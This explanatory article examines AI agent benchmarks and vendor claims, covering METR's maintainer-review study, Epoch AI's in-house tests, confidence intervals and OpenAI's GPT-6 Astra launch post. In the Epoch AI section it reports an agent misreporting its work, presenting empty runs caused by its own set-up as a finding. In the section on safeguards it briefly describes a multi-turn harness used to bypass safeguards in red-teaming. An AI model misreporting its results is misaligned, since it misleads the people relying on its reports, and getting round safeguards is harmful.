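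The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, which shows how much reviewers' judgements vary. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 points lower on average than their SWE-bench scores, compared with 35 points lower without it. Roughly half of the repairs that had passed the tests would not have been merged.

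Some reasons for rejection were more serious than others. Some repairs worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, problems that a contributor could often fix quickly. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or did not fix the fault. Claude Opus 4 solved only a few more tasks to the maintainers' satisfaction than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about code quality. A benchmark that records only passes and failures cannot show that kind of progress.

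METR does not claim that agents are unable to write acceptable code. Human contributors usually respond to comments, but each model had a single attempt and no chance to do so. The human repairs were the versions the projects finally merged, so the comparison was between the models' first drafts and finished human work. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the style problems.

Other features of the study could have affected the result in either direction. METR told the maintainers not to reject repairs for lacking new tests, which helped the agents. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human repairs, which would raise the human acceptance rate and lower the agents' adjusted rates. They also worked without the automatic checks they normally use.

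The study covers only 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. We can't estimate a current model's acceptance rate by extending the trend. Acceptance rates seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level, and it fell to about 4 points when METR counted only the leading models. The study still shows that a solution that passes the tests may not satisfy a maintainer, and the gap between the two rates needs to be measured again for each generation of models.

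Some newer benchmarks grade more of what a reviewer would care about. FrontierCode 2.0, for instance, combines tests with a rubric that a language model uses to judge the code. An agent that fails any essential check gets no credit for the task.

### Grading professional work

Most office work has no test suite, so evaluators need another way to judge reports, spreadsheets and presentations. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes how the firm grades AA-Briefcase, a private set of 91 tasks in which agents deliver files. The firm compares two models' files on whether they meet a rubric, how good the analysis is and how well it is presented. It then combines many such comparisons into an Elo rating, as in chess.

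An Elo rating ranks models but doesn't show whether their work is acceptable. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its comparisons with the lower-rated model, whether both write excellent reports or both write reports that a manager would send back. AA-Briefcase also runs each task only once, so it doesn't measure how consistently a model performs when a task is repeated.

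In GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, experts compare a model's deliverables with those of professionals in 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. Artificial Analysis has its own version, GDPval-AA. METR suspects that its lesson from code review applies there too, and that a high score can overstate how useful a model would be in a human workflow.

Other tests are closer to what a particular employer would care about. AutomationBench-AA, which covers 657 business workflows, gives no credit to an agent that breaks a guardrail, even if it reaches the objective. APEX-Agents contains banking, consulting and legal tasks and reports how often an agent succeeds in all eight attempts at a task.

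The freelance marketplace Upwork tested agents on 322 jobs that people had already completed to the client's satisfaction. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, expert freelancers wrote between 5 and 20 acceptance criteria for each job, and an agent had to meet all the critical ones for the job to count as complete. The test uses work that clients had paid for, but its criteria don't account for clients changing their minds about what they want after seeing a draft.

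The most recent results show that a model can lead overall and still be weak in an important field. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) covers 206 tasks in eleven fields, such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall in November but did badly at software engineering. Kan and colleagues found Fable 5.2 smart but expensive.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

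Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, using the standards it applies to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The agents had to gather the context they needed and use the staff's tools.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric's requirements on average. The paper still calls this a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither of these models met the employee standard, although they had the two highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

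The mistakes were often errors of judgement. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented this as a key finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused the problem. A person who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion from data that looked orderly. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to follow, but its chart was cluttered, while a human designer's was simple.

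The 65% is not comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 62.5% on ShellBench, because ShellBench gives no partial credit. An agent with an independent 65% chance of meeting each of eight criteria would meet all eight only 3% of the time. To meet all eight 61% of the time, it would need a 94% chance of meeting each one. An average over criteria can make an agent seem much closer to replacing an employee than it is. It can also hide how much work the agent has saved, since a person may only need to correct the remaining third.

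Epoch AI also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing solved tasks keeps the test difficult but also means the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The statement that no model met the standard therefore applies to the tasks still in the test, not to everything Epoch AI's staff do.

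### Errands on live websites

Agents have also struggled with more familiar work, such as booking a flight or placing an order. Hale (2026), in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*, described agents in September as still not great at browsing by themselves. ClawBench measures this with 153 everyday tasks on 144 live websites, where the pages can change at any time.

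According to the *ClawBench Leaderboard*, the grader captures the agent's final request to the website and checks that it has the right type and address. A language model then judges the request's contents. An agent that reached the checkout and ordered the wrong item could pass the first check but should fail the second.

Neurohive's *ClawBench* reports that the best model at the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33% of the errands on live websites, while agents scored 65 to 75% on older benchmarks that use copies of websites. Much stronger models have come out since, so the 33% is weak evidence of what agents can do at the end of 2026. The gap between scores on live sites and on copies is more likely to persist, because it comes partly from the sites.

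### From finished tasks to finished products

If agents complete more tasks, the people who use them should eventually produce more. In a field trial of AI tools from early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly with the tools than without them. The result surprised METR and other experts because the best models of that time could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. METR now finds it slightly less surprising, since many fixes that pass the tests need further work before anyone will merge them. The trial is too old to show whether today's agents slow developers down.

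Even a large speed-up in coding may only modestly increase the number of finished products. Suppose a release takes a company 100 hours, of which 36 go into writing code and 64 into deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and getting approval. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours shrink to about 13, and the whole release takes 77 hours. The company can then publish only about 30% more releases in the same time, even if the new code is as good as the old. However fast the coding became, each release would still need the 64 hours of other work.

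Faults in the agents' work could produce the same pattern. If reviewers send back half of an agent's repairs, coding activity rises, review takes longer, and few extra releases appear. The effects of faulty work and slow approval can't be separated in aggregate data, and in most companies both probably contribute. A trial that gave the same agent to teams with different review procedures could help distinguish them.

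Hong and colleagues' explanation involves both the model and the employer. While someone has to check and fix every piece of work, an agent saves only part of the effort, even if its scores are rising quickly. Once its output is usually acceptable on the first try, as with Epoch AI's charts, the employer can hand over the task. If this explanation is right, better agents may have little visible effect on a job for some time before having a large one.

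## Criteria for telling a measured gain from a marketing claim

Most buyers first learn about an agent from its developer's launch post, before they can try it on their own work. The post's wording determines how much evidence it needs, because phrases that sound equally impressive can commit a developer to very different claims.

### What common phrases commit a developer to

| Phrase | Evidence it needs |
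|---|---|
| "Can do" a kind of task | Successes that someone has checked for cheating, with the harness and budget behind them |
| "Reliably does" it | Several attempts at each task, and the share of tasks on which all of them succeed |
| "State of the art", "best model for agents" | Every serious rival on the same tasks under comparable conditions, and a lead larger than the noise |
| "Matches" a rival | A margin fixed in advance, and enough tasks to detect a larger difference |
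| "Saturates" a benchmark | Scores so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates the best models |
| "Human level" | Results from a described group of people on the same tasks, with comparable tools and time |

In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called the model "the best model for software engineering to date", but the post's own coding table supports only the claim that it is among the best. Astra had the highest listed score in three of the table's six rows. It trailed Claude Fable 5 by less than half a point on both versions of FrontierCode, and Claude Opus 5 by 1.1 points on a coding index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

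"Saturates" describes a benchmark, though readers tend to take it as describing an ability. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member network of governments, calls a benchmark saturated when it no longer usefully separates high-scoring models. OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4 with 98%, but the best rivals in OpenAI's table scored 87.8%, so the benchmark still separated them from Astra. OpenAI presumably meant that Astra had little left to gain on it.

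A saturated benchmark may also be easy. Epoch AI concluded that saturating the original OSWorld, a test of computer use, would show that a model can do simple tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) introduces a harder successor from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version of the old benchmark but completed only 20.6% of the new tasks.

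The most important detail in a claim of "human level" performance is which humans the model was compared with. OpenAI's post quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", meaning ARC-AGI-3. The claim rests on ARC Prize's finding that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Those tested were paid members of the public playing unfamiliar games, so the result doesn't support a comparison with professionals at their own jobs. Kamradt limited his claim with the words "on the benchmark", but people repeating the quotation can easily leave them out.

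A claim that one model matches another needs more evidence than it may seem to, because a small test will often miss a real difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits 17 published claims that a compressed model is about as good as the original, checking whether each test was large enough to detect the difference that the developer had dismissed as negligible. According to the paper, several of the claims are very probably correct, but the test offered for a correct claim may still fail to support it. The same applies when a company announces that its agent is on a par with a rival's after both have attempted 50 tasks.

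### What a report should disclose

In its May 2026 guide for outside testers, OpenAI asks them to use the strongest credible set-up when testing a claim about capability and to keep conditions fixed when testing a comparison. To test a claim that a model's safeguards work, they should use the strongest attack a realistic opponent could mount.

Testing safeguards with simple prompts can make them look much stronger than they are. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts used OpenAI's Codex to build a harness that inserted a reusable trick for bypassing the safeguards and kept it in place across turns. The experts obtained forbidden content across the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied. A developer that had tried only single prompts could honestly have reported that its model resisted them, but would have had no basis for claiming that it resisted experts.

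OpenAI wants evaluation reports to state:

- which kind of claim the test is meant to support;
- what the tasks are like;
- the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards;
- the limits on turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost;
- how the evaluators drew out the model's performance, and how close the test comes to the broader claim;
- how they looked for cheating, contamination, refusals and deliberate underperformance, and how any confirmed cases changed the score.

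This is a good list, though most launch posts, including OpenAI's own, don't satisfy it. Its main omission is statistical uncertainty. A report could meet every item and still claim a two-point lead without showing whether chance could explain it.

Public bodies set stricter criteria. In January 2026 the US standards institute, NIST, published AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks of language models and agents (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its scope). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reviews each practice. In the draft, NIST asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, to consider publishing results for individual tasks as well as averages, and to qualify their claims. It also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The International Network likewise wants standard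 errors or confidence intervals with every result.

OpenAI's list is more useful on harnesses and budgets, which matter most for agents. The International Network formally excludes agentic evaluations from its guide, though it says many of the guide's practices apply to them. A buyer would do best to ask for everything on OpenAI's list, plus an error margin and the task-level results.

The Princeton researchers would also ask how people will use the agent. They think an agent that is right 90% of the time may be adequate when a person checks its work but inadequate when nobody does.

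### When a difference is larger than the noise

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks it could have contained, and a model might have done better or worse on others. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of that share is approximately

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

A score of 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 3.0 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 71% to 83%. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on the same questions with different prompts and sampling settings, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

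Running the same tasks again averages out the randomness in the model's output but adds no new tasks, so *n* in the formula should stay at 198 even after ten runs. NIST has applied statistical models that handle such data more carefully to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. In many cases, these methods gave more precise estimates of the uncertainty than current techniques.

The difference between two agents' scores on separate sets of tasks is less certain than either score. Suppose agent A passes 150 of 200 tasks and agent B passes 140 of a different 200. The standard errors are 3.1 points for A and 3.2 for B. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 4.5 points. A's five-point lead is only 1.1 standard errors, so chance could easily produce it.

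But two agents usually attempt the same tasks, and some of the luck affects both. If the benchmark happens to contain many easy tasks, both scores rise and the gap between them may hardly change. A paired comparison removes this shared luck by looking only at tasks on which the agents had different results. If A alone passes *b* tasks and B alone passes *c*, A's lead is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

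√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

With 200 tasks and scores of 75% and 70%, the outcome depends on how often the agents disagree:

| Only A passes | Only B passes | A's lead | Standard error | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 tasks | 4 tasks | 5 points | 2.1 points | 2.4 |
| 40 tasks | 30 tasks | 5 points | 4.2 points | 1.2 |

The lead in the top row is unlikely to be due to chance, but the lead in the bottom row could well be. Readers can't distinguish the two cases using only the percentages, so task-level results are worth publishing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* shows that this is practical, with 1,835 task-level results from eight models.

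Reporting the best of several runs inflates a score, because the best run was usually lucky. Suppose a model performs equally well at six levels of reasoning effort, and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of six runs will average 2.5 points above the model's true score. With three runs, the excess is 1.7 points. A higher effort level may really be better, but part of the top run's margin will still be luck.

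The International Network's solution is to choose settings on one part of the benchmark and report the score on a separate part, typically 20 to 30% of the tasks. That works for a benchmark with thousands of questions, but with only 82 long tasks it would leave about 20 for the final score, with a standard error of around ten points. For agents, it seems better to fix the effort level in advance or publish results for every level, as ARC Prize did for Astra.

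### "The world's best computer use model"

OpenAI used this phrase as a heading in the Astra launch post. It is a comparison with every other model, so under OpenAI's own guide it needs a shared set of tasks, the same scoring and budget, and comparable harnesses. These are the results in the post's computer-use table, leaving out OpenAI's earlier model:

| Model | Agents' Last Exam | OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | ScreenSpot-Pro |
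|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% | 72.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 70.2% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48.7% | – | 87.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | – |

Eight of the twelve cells for other companies' models are empty. Claude Fable 5.1, the strongest of these rivals on Artificial Analysis's general index, has no results. Astra leads wherever a rival has a result, which counts in its favour, but a model can't be shown to be the best in the world without a result for its strongest competitor.

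OpenAI had a reason for one of the gaps. Anthropic had reported 77.9% for Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0, more than five points above Astra's 72.6%, but had modified both the tasks and the grading. OpenAI mentioned these modifications in a footnote and left the figure out. Printing the two scores side by side would have misled readers. OpenAI could have run Fable 5.1 itself under the official settings or made a narrower claim.

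OSWorld 2.0 is the most relevant of the three benchmarks. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim through an old company website. It has to follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order in an email account and a bank account, and ask the user about an inconsistency. A new email changes the task while the agent is working. A typical task in the benchmark takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

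The full benchmark has 108 tasks, but OpenAI used only those that work without internet access. *RSIAgent* (2026), which tests a different system on the same August release, reports that this offline subset has 82 tasks. Using the subset is reasonable because, according to Epoch AI, about a tenth of the tasks in the original OSWorld relied on live data, so their difficulty could change when websites changed.

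Astra's lead of 2.4 points over Opus 5 on 82 tasks equals the credit for about two tasks. The standard error of the lead is the standard deviation of the task-by-task score differences divided by √82. OpenAI's post gives only averages, so we have to guess the standard deviation. If it is 30 points, the standard error is 3.3 points, which is larger than the lead. At that standard deviation, a 2.4-point lead would need about 625 tasks to reach two standard errors. To reach two standard errors with 82 tasks, the standard deviation would have to be 11 points or less, which seems implausibly small for tasks this long.

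In *RSIAgent*'s experiments, one of the 82 tasks failed during set-up and counted as zero. Such a fault can lower a model's score by up to 1.2 points, half the gap between Astra and Opus 5.

The 72.6% is also a partial score. Each OSWorld 2.0 task averages about 27 checkpoints, and an agent gets credit for those it meets. An agent that collects every receipt but never submits the expense claim could score well, even though the employee would get no money. OSWorld 2.0 therefore uses full completion as its primary measure, which Epoch AI also charts. Opus 4.8's best run earned 54.8% of the partial credit but completed 20.6% of the tasks. OpenAI's launch post doesn't give the share of tasks that Astra completed.

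Partial credit separates weak agents that would all score near zero on full completion, but it can also rank runs differently than full completion does. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a results page from a company that helped develop the benchmark, lists a run of Opus 5 at high effort with 68.9% partial credit and 36.9% of tasks completed. A run at the next effort level earned more partial credit (73.1%) but completed fewer tasks (33.3%), so someone who wants finished work would prefer the first run.

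OpenAI notes below its tables that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". Other developers summarise their OSWorld 2.0 runs differently, according to notes on the leaderboard tracker Steel.dev. Anthropic reported the average of five runs for Opus 5 (70.6%), while Google reported the best of three for Gemini 4 Argon (69.2%). By the earlier calculation, if run-to-run noise is two points, the best of three is about 1.7 points higher than the average. Differences in reporting alone could therefore account for much of the gap between these companies' models.

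The benchmark's creators reproduced Opus 5's 70.2% score on the offline tasks, so it is better evidence than a rival's score from OpenAI's own test would have been. OpenAI also did not pick the score itself.

The post also says that Astra marks a new frontier in speed and safety, and the evidence for this claim is better in some ways. Astra scored 6.9 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol and took about 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with 75 for Sol. With the same assumed standard deviation, that gain is about two standard errors, so Astra is probably a real improvement on its predecessor. On an internal test of unsafe computer use, OpenAI reports a rate of 2.4% for Astra and 9.5% for Fable 5.1, using a generic harness for both companies' models. The gap is large, and this comparison includes the missing rival. But OpenAI wrote the test and chose tasks likely to provoke misbehaviour,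 and outsiders can't check whether those tasks happened to suit Astra.

The OSWorld evidence supports the claim that Astra is faster and probably better at computer use than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it earns about as much partial credit as Opus 5 on 82 offline tasks. How Astra compares with Fable 5.1 is unknown.

### What independent tests found

No one outside OpenAI seems to have published an OSWorld 2.0 score for GPT-6 Astra. Snorkel AI had no row for the model on 5 December 2026, three months after the launch. The problem is not limited to Astra, since Steel.dev notes that reproductions by people who did not help create the benchmark are still rare.

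Snorkel AI's results give a sense of how much scores can vary. Snorkel AI lists two runs of Opus 5 at maximum effort with the same method of calling tools. One earned 77.7% of the partial credit and completed 44.3% of the tasks, and the other earned 68.3% and completed 31.4%. The page doesn't explain the difference. Neither completion rate corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 108 or 82, so Snorkel AI may have left some tasks out or averaged several runs. The 9.4-point gap in partial credit is almost four times Astra's lead over Opus 5. If the task sets were comparable, Opus 5 would be ahead of Astra by the higher score and behind it by the lower one.

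Artificial Analysis tested Astra in time for its release, but not on computer use. The firm's *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model level with GPT-5.6 Sol and about five points behind Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of mostly text-based tests. On the Coding Agent Index, Astra scored 67 in Codex, while Fable 5.1 led with 70 in Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI left Fable 5.1's cell for that index blank in its table.

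OpenAI begins its post by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The Intelligence Index results in the same post give Astra 61.2, below Fable 5.1 (65.7), Opus 5 (63.1) and Fable 5 (62.1). These results count against "most intelligent", but they can't refute the claim about computer use, which the index does not measure.

The independent tests better support a claim about efficiency. Artificial Analysis found that Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol on the coding index and scored two points higher at about the same cost, even though Astra's price per token was 2.5 times as high. Astra also matched Fable 5's score for less than half the cost per task. For a company with a large volume of coding work, this efficiency could matter more than which model ranks first.

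### Agent washing

Astra is an agent when it runs in Codex, whatever its rank. But some vendors engage in agent washing, which means selling ordinary software, such as a chatbot or a scripted workflow, as an agent. The research firm Gartner used the term in June 2025, when it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agentic AI vendors were genuine.

A buyer can often detect agent washing without a benchmark by deliberately causing an error. If the ledger in the earlier invoice example rejects an entry, a script will carry on or crash, whereas an agent should respond by changing its next action. The buyer can also ask for the log of a run that had problems, and ask whether a person did any of the steps.

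Regulators can act without a legal definition of "agent" because general rules against deceiving customers and investors already apply. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that its service performs like a professional unless it has evidence. This legally binding requirement is much the same as the one for "human level" in the table of phrases.

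The US Securities and Exchange Commission brought a case in January 2025 against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but most orders needed human help.

Both companies had made claims with little or no evidence. Regulators would find it much harder to act against a launch post like Astra's, where every number may be accurate and footnotes disclose many of the conditions. The heading overstates the results, but a company could defend it as opinion or ordinary boasting. Buyers therefore can't count on regulators to police claims based on small benchmark leads.

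### The case for developers' figures

On launch day, a developer's figures are often the only ones available, and buyers can at least use them to decide which models to try first. The International Network also advises independent evaluators to check their early results against developers' published scores, because a large discrepancy can reveal a bug in the evaluation or a provider that is serving a degraded copy of the model.

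Checking an evaluation for bugs can introduce bias. An evaluator who looks for bugs only when a score falls short of the developer's will fix errors that lowered scores but miss those that raised them. Independent results will then drift towards the published ones. Evaluators can avoid this by looking just as hard for errors when their score is higher than expected.

Developers also complain, with some justice, that outsiders test their models badly. OpenAI's guide treats avoidable underperformance as a measurement failure. For example, it says GPT-5.5 does better on long cyber tasks when the harness summarises its earlier work, so a tester who leaves this feature out will underestimate what the model can do on those tasks. Academic studies can have a related problem when they use old models. A careful study of GPT-3.5 may be correct but tell readers little about current AI. *Frontier Lag*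 (2026) audits how researchers in applied fields report which model version they used and how they elicited its performance. It argues that the number of possible configurations is growing faster than reporting practices can adapt.

Independent results can also arrive too late to help. *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), from Yutori, a company with a competing agent, noted on 3 September, the day Astra came out, that the benchmark's official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June. By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the original 72.6% may never get an independent check. Publishing Astra's and Opus 5's scores on each of the 82 tasks would have let outsiders make the paired comparison on launch day.
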